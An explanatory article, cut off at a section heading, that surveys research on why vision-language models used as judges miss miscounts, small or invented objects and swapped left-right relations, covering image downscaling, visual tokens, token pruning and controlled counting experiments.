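# Miscounts, small objects and spatial errors missed by vision-language judges

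## How a vision-language judge reads an image and trains another model

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and writes text in reply. It can describe a photograph, answer a question about a chart or transcribe a street sign. Developers also use these models as judges, which score one answer or compare two that other models have written about an image. The verdicts are used to rank models or to train them, and a model that learns from them is called the student. Judges often fail to mark down an answer that gives a wrong count, misses or invents a small object, or swaps left and right, and a student that learns from such verdicts may pick up the same errors.

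A photograph shows a harbour with seven boats and a small buoy to the left of a pier. One model writes, "There are seven boats. A small buoy floats to the left of the pier." Another writes, "Eight boats rest at their moorings in soft morning light, while a small buoy bobs to the right of the pier." The second description is more pleasant to read, but it miscounts the boats and puts the buoy on the wrong side of the pier, so a judge that prefers it rewards both errors along with the prose.

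### From pixels to a verdict

A language model computes with vectors, lists of numbers that usually stand for pieces of words, so software must first turn the photograph into vectors of the same kind. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that have the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a connector (called a merger in the report) and a large language model.

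An image may be downscaled before any of these parts runs, and no later step can restore the lost detail. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, images for newer Claude models are downscaled when the longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels or the image would need more than 4,784 visual tokens, the vectors through which image regions reach the language model. For models before Claude 4.7, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels therefore reaches an older model at 1,456 by 819, and a buoy 40 pixels wide arrives about 15 pixels wide. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail. The "low" setting fits an image for GPT-6 Astra into a square of 512 pixels a side, and the company recommends the "original" setting for detecting small objects. Open models have also loosened their limits. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448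 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), while versions since Qwen2-VL let the number of visual tokens grow with the image.

Software then cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. For Gemma 3, an open model from Google, an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The grid is placed without regard to where objects are, so a buoy can fall inside one patch or straddle four, and two boats in the distance can share one.

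The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for a piece of hull also reflects the water and the pier nearby. Developers usually begin by training the encoder to match images with captions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives this as the first training stage for Qwen2.5-VL. Such training probably does little for counting, because the caption "boats in a harbour" fits a photograph of seven boats as well as one of eight, and the encoder can match it to either without distinguishing them. The second stage trains all three parts together on questions about images, which can correct some of this weakness if enough of the questions are about numbers and positions.

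Next, the connector merges neighbouring patch vectors and converts them to the language model's format, producing the visual tokens. Gemma 3 averages each four-by-four block of patches, which reduces 4,096 patches to 256 tokens. If the buoy fills one patch and open water the other fifteen, the buoy contributes a sixteenth of the average. Qwen3-VL merges two-by-two blocks with a small network instead of averaging them, and *VTCBench* (2025) puts its output for an image of the same size at 784 tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that in Qwen's version, these extra features keep the same grid and number of tokens. They may carry detail that the last encoder layer has smoothed away, but they add no resolution.

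The language model then receives the visual tokens along with the judge's instructions and the answer under review. No visual token contains the number seven or the word "left", so the model has to work out both the count and the spatial relation. Qwen3-VL gives each visual token a horizontal and a vertical position, and the model has to compare the positions of the buoy's tokens with those of the pier's. To count the boats, it has to pick them out among hundreds of tokens and tally them. It writes its verdict one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the instructions, the answer it is grading and what it has already written.

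At this last stage, the judge can fail to use detail that survived every earlier step. The tokens may hold enough information to place the buoy correctly, yet the verdict may still follow the wording of the description. More pixels would help if the buoy had been lost from the input, but not if the judge had that information and didn't use it.

Anthropic warns developers that Claude's counts may be approximate, especially with many small objects, and that its localization is approximate. OpenAI lists counting and precise spatial localization among its models' limitations. Neither warning includes an error rate.

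### Two ways to ask for a verdict

In single-answer scoring the judge grades one answer at a time, usually from 1 to 5. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested judges with prompts modelled on common practice. Adapted to the harbour, and shortened, their basic prompt for this format would run:

> Grade the answer below about the attached photograph. Consider whether it is correct, relevant, complete and clear, whether the image supports it, and whether it invents anything. Explain briefly, then give a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (good). Question: What does the photograph show? Answer: Eight boats rest at their moorings in soft morning light, while a small buoy bobs to the right of the pier.

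A judge that catches both errors might write that the photograph shows seven boats and a buoy on the left, and give the description a 2. If it misses them, it might call the description vivid and complete and give it a 5.

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and picks the better:

> Two assistants answered the question below about the attached photograph. Choose the better answer, considering accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. Explain briefly, then write A, B, C (equally good) or D (both unacceptable). Question: What does the photograph show? Answer A: There are seven boats. A small buoy floats to the left of the pier. Answer B: Eight boats rest at their moorings in soft morning light, while a small buoy bobs to the right of the pier.

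The correct output is A. B means the judge chose the wrong description, and C means it treated the errors as harmless. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so Khan and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped.

When a judge grades the eight-boat description alone, nothing in the text suggests that the number is wrong, so the judge must decide to count the boats without a cue. When it sees both descriptions, the differences in number (seven or eight) and position (left or right) show it what to check. However, the pairwise prompt lists depth, creativity and detail alongside accuracy, and the wrong description can fairly gain credit on the first three for mentioning the soft morning light.

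Wording and scales vary between projects. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) has judges pick the better of two captions for an image, or grade a single caption from 0 to 1. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes MLLM-as-a-Judge, an early benchmark for such judges, which adds a third task, ranking a batch of answers by quality. Some developers also give the judge a reference answer that they assume is correct.

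### How verdicts become training

The basic unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question about an image, with one labelled better. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, write it as a triple of query, preferred answer and rejected answer, where the query holds both the image and the user's prompt. A judge can produce a pair by comparing two answers directly, or by scoring each one separately and marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. If both harbour descriptions get a 4, there is no pair, and the student learns nothing about boats from them. If the judge prefers the eight-boat description, the label is reversed, which is worse than having no pair.

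Developers can train a student directly on such pairs with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the student to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the student from before training. A correctly labelled harbour pair pushes the student towards "seven" and "left", while a reversed pair pushes it towards "eight" and "right". The label covers the whole answer without marking which words made it preferred, so a student can learn a miscount along with a style.

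Developers can also train the student with a reward model, which scores the quality of an answer. They can fit the reward model to a large collection of preference pairs, or skip that step and use a judge's scores directly as the reward. The student then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains a widely used version in which the student writes several answers to one question and training compares each reward with the group's average. If an answer that miscounts seven boats as eight scores as high as one with the correct count, training does not discourage the error. If the wrong answer's prose earns it one more point, training favours it.

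The Qwen Team combined these signals when training Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. During reinforcement learning, it used fixed rules where software could check an answer. For open-ended answers, it used a judge, either Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or the text-only model Qwen3, to score each answer against a reference. A reference helps only with the facts it contains. If it mentions seven boats but leaves out the buoy, a text-only judge cannot tell whether the buoy is on the left or the right. Before reinforcement learning, the team also used reward models to filter the examples from which the student first learned to follow instructions.

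A judge can also affect a finished system's output without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates several answers and the judge chooses which one to keep.

People could do all of this work, and researchers still measure AI judges against human judgment. Park and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive and slow, and that annotators disagree. The graduate students who labelled pairs for Li and colleagues needed about 65 seconds for each, and at that pace 100,000 pairs would take some 1,800 hours. At Anthropic's prices, processing a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $5.18, so 100,000 images cost roughly $520 before the charges for text. On a sample of 100 pairs, the students' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

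### Three kinds of error

A miscount is a stated number that does not match the objects in the image, such as eight boats when the image shows seven. Published categories are often broader. Khan and colleagues' class of numerical errors includes percentages, dates and measurements as well as counts, and their worked example takes a percentage read from a billboard and changes it from 25 to 20. A judge can miss that error even if it counts objects well, so a result for the whole class is limited evidence of how well a judge detects miscounts.

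An object error is a mistake about whether something is in the image. A description might omit a buoy that is there or add a lighthouse that isn't. Small objects are especially difficult because they occupy few image patches and a description without them still sounds complete.

A reversed spatial relation names the right objects but swaps their arrangement, such as placing a buoy to the right of a pier when it is to the left. Khan and colleagues put these errors in a separate class that also covers orientation and containment. Li and colleagues count position errors as recognition errors, along with misread text, scenes and faces, so their recognition figures can't be used to measure left-right errors specifically.

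Miscounts and missed objects can have the same cause. If a model describes seven boats as six, it may have overlooked a dinghy, or it may have detected all seven and counted wrong, and the text alone doesn't show which. It therefore makes sense to classify errors by what the answer states. "Six boats" is a miscount whatever caused it, and a buoy that the answer never mentions is a missed object. A judge that checks a miscount should object, because the count is false. When the answer omits an object, every sentence in it may still be true, so the judge has to decide whether a complete answer needed to mention that object.

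Left and right depend on the frame of reference. In the image's frame, the buoy is to the left of the pier because it lies nearer the left edge of the photograph. If an angler stands on the pier facing the camera, "the buoy is on the angler's right" is correct, even though "the buoy is to the right of the pier" is wrong in the image's frame. If the angler turns their back to the camera, the buoy is on the left in both frames. A question that tests for spatial errors has to specify the frame, or the judge may be marked wrong for a defensible reading.

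### Misreading the image and deferring to the answer

Two kinds of error can lead a judge to accept a description of eight boats when the image shows seven. In a perception failure, the judge misreads the image and counts eight boats, so the wrong description looks right. In response anchoring, the judge counts seven boats when asked directly but still accepts the description that says eight.

Park and colleagues, who draw this distinction, tell the cases apart by asking the judge a direct question. For the harbour, they would ask how many boats the photograph shows, separately from the grading task. The judge makes an error if it scores the eight-boat description at least as high as the correct one. A tie counts as an error because the wrong description has gone unpenalised. The error is classed as a perception failure if the judge's direct answer was wrong, and as response anchoring if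 it answered "seven".

The direct question is an imperfect test because a judge may answer "seven" by luck. A bigger problem is that the question directs the judge to the boats, which the grading prompt does not do. Response anchoring in this sense therefore includes both judges that counted correctly but followed the text anyway and judges that could have counted but never did. The diagnosis also applies to only one fact at a time. Within the same verdict, a judge can be wrong about the boats because it misread them and wrong about the buoy because it relied on the description.

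## Experiments on small objects, resolution and visual tokens

A judge cannot penalise a mistake about a small object, such as a buoy, if the object is unrecognisable in the visual input it receives. Researchers have measured such losses by changing an object's size, an image's resolution or the number of visual tokens. The models under test answered questions or described images, and none of the experiments measured how well a model grades another model's answer. The results therefore apply to perception failures, not to how often a judge accepts an error that it could see. A judge also reads an answer along with the image, and that answer may direct it to particular objects, such as boats, or suggest a wrong number.

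### The arithmetic of a small bird

Earlier open models such as LLaVA-1.5 resized every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which *Look Before You Zoom* (2026) gives as a reason why models overlook small objects. A bird 100 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would shrink to about 8.4 pixels and fill about 36% of one of these models' 14-by-14-pixel patches. If the connector then merges patches two by two, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the bird takes up about 9% of that area.

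Current models accept much larger images. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, list their limits and give a formula for the most tokens an object can span from side to side when a model receives the whole image:

S = m × √(N / (W × H))

Here m is the object's width in pixels, N is the largest number of tokens the model accepts for an image, and W and H are the image's width and height in pixels. The formula applies to GPT, Claude and Qwen models, which scale an image to fit their limit. Gemini 4 fits every image into a fixed grid about 33 tokens wide, so there the bird spans 100 × 33/4,000 tokens. For a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the results are:

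| Model | Visual tokens per image | Bird's width in tokens | Bird's area in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336-pixel encoder, patches merged two by two | 144 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 4 | about 1,090 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | about 2,500 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,784 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | 8,192 | 2.6 | 6.8 |

The 100-pixel bird is no longer a hard case for most of these models, but a bird 20 pixels wide in the same photograph spans half a token in GPT-6.1 and less than a fifth of one in Gemini 4. The bird's width in tokens grows with the square root of the number of tokens in the image, so doubling that number widens the bird by only 41%.

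*CIVET* (2025) tested models on objects of two sizes in images of 336, 672 and 1,344 pixels a side. Every model was less accurate on the smaller objects in most cases. But resolution does not explain every miscount. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models answered counting questions about images altered to contradict what they had memorized. Tripling the image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

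### Two reasons models miss small objects

Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. Their 3,398 images consisted of architectural drawings, floor plans, 150 natural photographs and 2,769 controlled test images. In each request, they gave the model an image and one example of the object to find, and asked for the number of instances and the centre of each. A returned point was a hit if it lay within half an object's width of a real instance. The main measure was recall, defined as the share of objects the model located.

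Shi and colleagues found that models miss small objects for two reasons. One is that an object gets too few tokens. Gemini 3.8 lets developers change the number of tokens while the pixels stay the same, which isolates this cause. For objects 8 pixels wide, its recall at the three available settings was 0.44, 0.54 and 0.71. The width at which a model found half of the objects ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 tokens across models, and Shi and colleagues recommend 1.5 tokens as a safe width for all of them. Newer models can detect objects that span fewer tokens. Gemini 3.8 reached 90% recall and precision (the share of its reported points that were correct) when objects were 0.76 tokens wide, while Gemini 4 did so at 0.29 tokens on the same grid.

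The other reason is that the model has to search for and report too much in one request. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the canvas and object sizes fixed and added more objects. Qwen3-VL found both objects when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96. In another test, they packed eight pieces of a drawing into one image for GPT-5.6 without shrinking anything. Recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47, although a packed image held a median of only four objects to report. In the controlled test, 335 of the 336 calls ended normally, so running out of room to write does not explain the misses.

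This second limit has also loosened. With objects 1.5 tokens wide, Qwen3-VL kept recall near 90% up to about 16 objects per request and Claude Opus 5.5 up to about 130, while GPT-6.1 showed no drop at 324. Those figures come from clean test images, but on crowded floor plans sent as whole images, GPT-6.1 found 63% of the symbols, Claude Opus 5.5 51% and Gemini 4 50%.

A judge usually has a harder search than these models did. Shi and colleagues showed each model what to look for and asked for nothing else, whereas a judge gets no reference picture of the buoy and must also check every other claim in the answer. If the answer omits the buoy, the prompt may not mention it. But a judge doesn't have to return exact coordinates, so some of the misses in this study might not matter for judging.

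### When cropping helps and when it harms

If an object is too small in the whole image, the image can be cut into pieces and each piece sent separately. Shi and colleagues proved that this cannot lower expected recall if no piece shows an object with fewer tokens than the whole image would and neighbouring pieces overlap by at least the width of one object. The overlap is needed because a cut can run through an object. Splitting images into quarters without overlap cut through 9% to 19% of the objects in their data.

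The proof assumes that a model does not perform worse when it gets extra tokens for the same content or when other content is removed from view. In a controlled test of eight models, these two assumptions yielded 40 predictions about which of two requests would find more objects. Of these, 24 held with statistical significance and none failed significantly.

The gains were largest where objects had been smallest. On 34 architectural drawings, splitting by this rule raised recall from 0.62 to 0.90 for Gemini 3.8, from 0.85 to 0.98 for Gemini 4 and from 0.37 to 0.56 for Qwen3-VL. GPT-6.1 already found 97% of the symbols without it. Splitting used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many input tokens across the two sets of drawings and floor plans, which is a large increase for a judge that labels 100,000 pairs. On 150 ordinary photographs, splitting into quarters at the same scale raised F1 (which combines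 recall and precision) on small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Cropping does harm when the software first rescales the image to a standard size. One common method makes every symbol 44 pixels wide before cropping. This enlarges the symbols on a huge drawing, but on a small drawing it shrank them from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Where symbols were already large, the method lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data. Sending more pixels can also lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues sent full drawing sheets through GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.89 for the same sheets at 1,600 pixels. Elsewhere in the data, all four violations of their assumptions involved OpenAI models that received images larger than the study's standard input.

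Better recall does not guarantee a correct count. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact number for 32.2% of images when it answered directly, 25.2% when it could crop, and 6.3% when a script cut the images into tiles. The two studies need not conflict, because they measure different things. Finding 19 of 20 boats gives a recall of 95% but a wrong count. Shi and colleagues note that if a model handles each object correctly with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% error rate per object, the chance of a correct count is 93% for seven boats and 37% for a hundred. Tiling can also cause a boat to be counted twice if it appears in two tiles.

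A crop also removes the surroundings that spatial relations depend on. The AllSpark Team tested this in *ResVision* (2026) by showing a model an enlarged detail from each of 50 images and asking it to locate the detail in the complete scene. The model succeeded 72% of the time with both the crop and the whole image, but only 40% to 58% of the time with the crop alone, enlarged 1.5 to 4 times. A judge with a cropping tool would therefore do better to keep the whole photograph in view when it checks which side of the pier the buoy is on.

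### Counts that the tokens hold and the model cannot report

*ResVision* also follows an image through Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent open model, from the first patch vectors to the finished visual tokens. This separates detail lost in encoding from detail that the language model receives but does not use.

Some detail is lost between the first patch vectors and the finished tokens. The AllSpark Team showed the model increasingly fine striped patterns and tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the pattern from the vectors. The formula worked on the first patch vectors even with more than 16 pairs of light and dark stripes across the width of a token. On the finished tokens, it failed beyond 0.77 pairs per token, which means that a pair had to be at least about 1.3 tokens wide. The finished tokens also hardly changed when the light and dark stripes in a fine pattern swapped places.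 A narrow gap between two moored boats could be lost in the same way, making them look like one long boat.

An object's position relative to the token grid also affects how it is encoded. When the researchers moved a fixed pattern from the centre of a token towards its edge, the first patch vectors changed sharply as the pattern split across two tokens. The finished tokens preserved more of the pattern but still varied with its position. Two identical buoys a few pixels apart can therefore reach the language model in different forms.

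The counting experiment gives the clearest case of detail that survives and goes unused. The team drew strips that were ten tokens wide and contained 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 or 20 objects. For each number they made 60 strips, 45 for training a readout and 15 for testing. The readout was a linear classifier, which multiplies every value in the visual tokens by a learned weight, adds up the results for each of the seven possible counts and picks the highest. The vision-language model itself did not change. On the test strips, the readout and the language model performed as follows:

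| Objects per token | Readout correct | Language model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (6 or 8 objects) | 100% | 93.3–100% |
| 1 (10 objects) | 100% | 26.7% |
| Above 1 (12 to 20 objects) | 100% | 0% |

The readout sees the image only through the tokens and computes only a weighted sum of them. If it separates strips with 12 objects from strips with 15, the tokens must differ systematically between the two, so the encoder cannot have erased the difference at that density. The language model received the same tokens and never gave the right number, so the failure lies in how it gathers and counts the information in them.

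This inference has limits. The readout chose among seven numbers after training on 315 strips, while the language model could answer with any number and was not trained on them. The readout may also have learned a cue that correlates with the count, such as how much of the strip the objects cover, without distinguishing individual objects. There were only 15 test strips per number, so the 26.7% accuracy at ten objects represents four correct answers. The experiment shows that the tokens contained enough information to tell these strips apart, but a photograph of boats at different distances could be harder for the readout too.

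A judge with this kind of failure would give a wrong number when asked directly how many boats there are, so the test by Park and colleagues would record a perception failure even though the tokens held the count. The remedy might still differ from the one for a lost object. Training could teach the language model to use the tokens better, or enlarging the image could spread the boats over more tokens.

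### Merging, pruning and resampling

Processing visual tokens takes a lot of compute, so developers often reduce their number further. *QMoP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups these token compression methods into three families. Merging, which the paper calls pooling, combines neighbouring tokens into one. It keeps the layout of the scene but treats a patch of empty water and a patch with a buoy alike, so small details fade. Pruning scores the tokens and deletes those that seem least important. The remaining tokens keep their detail, but a buoy whose tokens score low is lost, and deletions can disturb the spatial order. Resampling replaces the image's tokens with a smaller set of learned queries, each of which collects information from the whole image. It captures overall content well, but Li and colleagues found that it tends to miss fine visual cues and introduce hallucinations.

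How much pruning harms a judge depends on which details the method discards, and small objects are at obvious risk. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes a kitchen photograph with bananas beneath a microwave. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the bananas correctly with all its tokens, but answered "none" after pruning to 11.1% of them. This is only one example, but the pruning method took the question into account and still kept too little of the bananas. *RoRA* (2026) found that setting tokens aside for the object in the question improved localisation over FastV, an older pruning method, on all eight test sets. Such methods would probably help a judge less when an answer leaves out an object such as the buoy, because no word in the prompt would mark its tokens as worth keeping.

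A model can lose most of its ability to locate objects even when almost no visual information is missing. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025), deleting 1% of the visual tokens reduced MiniGPTv2's score on RefCOCO, a test that asks a model to locate an object from a description, from 87.35 to 18.58. Its score on GQA, a general question-answering test, fell only from 59.6 to 58.77. The deleted tokens can hardly have contained most of the objects. The paper attributes the loss to a shift in the position numbers attached to the remaining tokens, which left the model able to recognise objects but not to locate them. A judge with the same fault could describe an image correctly but be unable to tell left from right reliably.

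*Nüwa* (2026) found a milder version of the same contrast in tests of many pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5. The model largely kept its accuracy on general questions, though the methods often did no better than simple baselines. All of them reduced accuracy on localisation. Averaging neighbouring tokens worked best for localisation, probably because it preserves some of the spatial structure.

Much of this damage comes from keeping the wrong tokens. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, searched for the best tokens to keep instead of relying on a quick scoring rule. For each image, a stronger model wrote about 34 questions with answers, and the search repeatedly added the token that most increased the probability of the right answers. On 180 images, Qwen3-VL-4B with a fifth of its tokens chosen this way reached 96% of its full performance, compared with 83% for the best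 existing method. With the search, it still reached 91% when the researchers removed search questions that overlapped with the test questions.

The search takes about half an hour per image on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for routine judging. It also helped most with documents and charts. Its advantage over other methods was uneven on V*Bench, a test of small objects, and RealWorldQA, which includes questions about counts and directions. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna judge longer descriptions. For Qwen3-VL, the search's average lead was 1.04 points out of 5 on document images but only 0.12 on V*Bench images. The small objects may have made little difference to the descriptions, or the judge may have missed them, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

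### Removing tokens from a hallucination test

POPE, a common test for hallucinated objects, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. If correct answers required close inspection, deleting visual tokens at random should lower the score considerably. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted 75% of the visual tokens, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025), removing two thirds of the tokens at random raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE score from 80.1 to 84.2 but lowered its score for reading text from 30.2 to 24.8.

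One explanation is that a deleted token's content survives in its neighbours, because the encoder has already mixed information between them. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* that each token in Molmo, an open model, represents all the objects in an image to some extent. They used pictures of up to 200 simple shapes, and the more objects a picture contained, the less compressible its tokens were. A few surviving tokens might therefore be enough to show that boats are present but not to count them.

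Shrinking the image before it enters the encoder rules out this kind of survival. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank images to a tenth of their width and height, which left Qwen2-VL-7B with 1% of the tokens. Its POPE score fell from 88.4 to 72.8, and its score on ChartQA, which asks about charts, fell from 81.6 to 12.1. At milder reductions, plain shrinking beat more sophisticated compression methods on most general tests. Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions in these tests need only a coarse impression of the whole image.

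Lan and colleagues also took questions whose correct answer was yes and blacked out the object each one asked about. Qwen3-VL-32B said yes to 96% of the questions with the original images and 90% with the object blacked out. The object's outline was still visible and could have given it away, so they blacked out a whole rectangle around it, and the figure fell to 74%. In a stricter version, they replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made the correct answer no, but the models still said yes to between 27% and 63% of the questions. According to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*, this version used 117 images, enough to establish the pattern but not to rank the models closely.

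These models use the image, since their accuracy on POPE fell to around 50% without one, but much of the information they take from it is about the setting. A baseball field makes a glove likely, as a harbour does a buoy. Guessing from the setting gives the right answer on POPE whenever the likely object is present, and POPE has no questions about counts or positions. A high POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model, acting as a judge, would catch an invented buoy in a harbour, and no evidence that it would catch a wrong count of boats.

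Lan and colleagues replaced the photographs with a black image and added "unknown" as a permitted answer. Six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it for 11% of the questions. A judge that behaved the same way would return a grade whether or not it could see the object in question.

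## Controlled tests of counting and spatial relations

A model can miscount large, clear boats, or find both the buoy and the pier but swap left and right. To separate these errors from the effects of small size, researchers draw simple scenes and control the number, type and position of the objects. The models again answer direct questions, so a wrong answer corresponds to a perception failure in a judge.

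### Number, type and layout

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, placed one to nine identical shapes in separate cells of a black nine-by-nine grid. They asked seven models how many shapes there were and listed the possible answers, so a guess had an 11% chance of being right. PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, did best with 74.9%, followed by LLaVA-OneVision with 67.5% and Qwen2-VL with 64.7%. CLIP, an older model that can only match images with texts, got 20.5%. Shape affected accuracy more than colour did. Averaged over the models, accuracy ranged from 45.2% for cyan squares to 59.2% for magenta circles.

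Accuracy generally fell as the number of shapes grew. Models counted nine shapes more accurately than six, seven or eight only when the prompt listed the possible answers, perhaps because a model that could tell only that there were many shapes picked the largest number listed. Without the list, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 also became about 4 points more accurate overall, which suggests that numbers in a prompt can interfere with counting. A judge's prompt contains such a number whenever the description being judged states one.

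*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Qwen, Kimi and InternVL families on images of up to 50 objects, starting with black circles on a white background. The average error was mostly below 10% of the true number for fewer than ten objects, but it grew steeply beyond 30. Stripes, checks and other patterns made the counts less accurate. When asked a general question about the number of objects, the models gave the exact number for only 9% to 27% of the images, depending on the model and the type of image.

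Mentioning the background in the question usually reduced the error, but mentioning the objects' texture lowered accuracy. When the question specified pattern, colour and shape together, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on textured objects fell from 24% to 13%. A description that mentions "seven blue-and-white striped boats" could lower a judge's accuracy in the same way.

Real scenes mix several types of object. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, drew triangles, circles and squares in black outline, with 1 to 20 of each type and no overlaps. They asked eight models for the number of every type in the image and scored the share of types with an exactly correct count. Four of the models did as follows:

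| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |

The wrong counts were usually close to the true number. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average error was 4% of the true number with one type of shape and 7% with three. A judge with errors this small could still miss a plausible miscount, such as eight boats for seven, because that is also close to the true number.

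Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the mixture of types, but their images with three types also contain about three times as many shapes, so crowding could account for part of it. Alghisi and colleagues came nearer to separating the two causes. They had models count magenta circles and added other shapes as distractors. With the same number of distractors, small red stars lowered average accuracy by 14 points and large red circles by 23, so similarity matters as well as crowding. The average loss also grew with the number of distractors, from 14 points with one to 21 with nine, although InternVL3's accuracy rose by 6 points with nine. For a judge counting sailing boats, motorboats of the same size would presumably be more disruptive than gulls.

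Five of the seven models tested by Alghisi and colleagues counted closely packed shapes more accurately than scattered ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because several packed shapes could fall into one image patch. InternVL3 got 66.9% of the packed shapes right and 55.1% of the scattered ones, perhaps because counting scattered shapes required it to combine information from distant parts of the image. PaliGemma 2 did better on the scattered shapes, with 77.6% right compared with 59.8% for the packed ones. Every shape had its own cell, so the results may not apply to objects that partly hide one another, such as boats.

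When Guo and colleagues told the eight models to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results, accuracy fell for seven of them. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, dropped from 60% to 47%. The baseline is the accuracy on images with one type of shape, so the comparison overstates the harm if the new prompt was also tested on images with mixed shapes. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that adding a line such as "count carefully, one side at a time" would make a judge reliable.

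### Counts from memory

A model can answer some counting questions without counting. Dogs have four legs and the Adidas logo has three stripes, so a model that recognises the subject already has a likely answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tests models on images where that answer is wrong. The researchers altered familiar subjects to produce birds with three legs, mammals with five, flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a piece missing, and they discarded any image in which the change was unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the originals correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge.

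The average overstates how well the models counted because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%, and the score for animal legs was 2.12%. The same models had a perfect score on the original images, so a correct count of a familiar subject is almost no evidence that a model counted.

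The pattern of wrong answers suggests that recognition replaces counting, and further tests support this. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. The background helps to identify the subject, and removing it raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of predicted answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. The researchers also cropped the animal images, which enlarged the legs and could have helped. Higher resolution alone had made little difference, though, so enlargement is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

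The researchers also trained a linear readout on the output of vision encoders, and it counted the legs correctly 95.26% of the time. The extra leg therefore left a trace in the encoders' output, even though the models' answers didn't reflect it. But an image generator had added the extra legs and may have left other traces that the readout could use, so this result doesn't prove that the encoders represented each leg separately.

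Expectations can also come from the image itself. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. In 43.45% of cases, models asked about that cell gave the number that fit the pattern. The grids were new, so the models could not have remembered that number. Harbours have no standard number of boats, so memory is unlikely to make a judge count seven boats as eight. But if every berth along a pier except one holds two boats, a judge might report two in that berth as well.

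Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote more reasoning and then declined, though they may have reasoned longest about the hardest images. o3 wrote no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, helped little. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, whose developers trained them to count, averaged 36.02% and gave the remembered answer less than half as often as the five general models. Reliance on memory therefore seems to depend at least partly on training.

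### From the encoder to the written number

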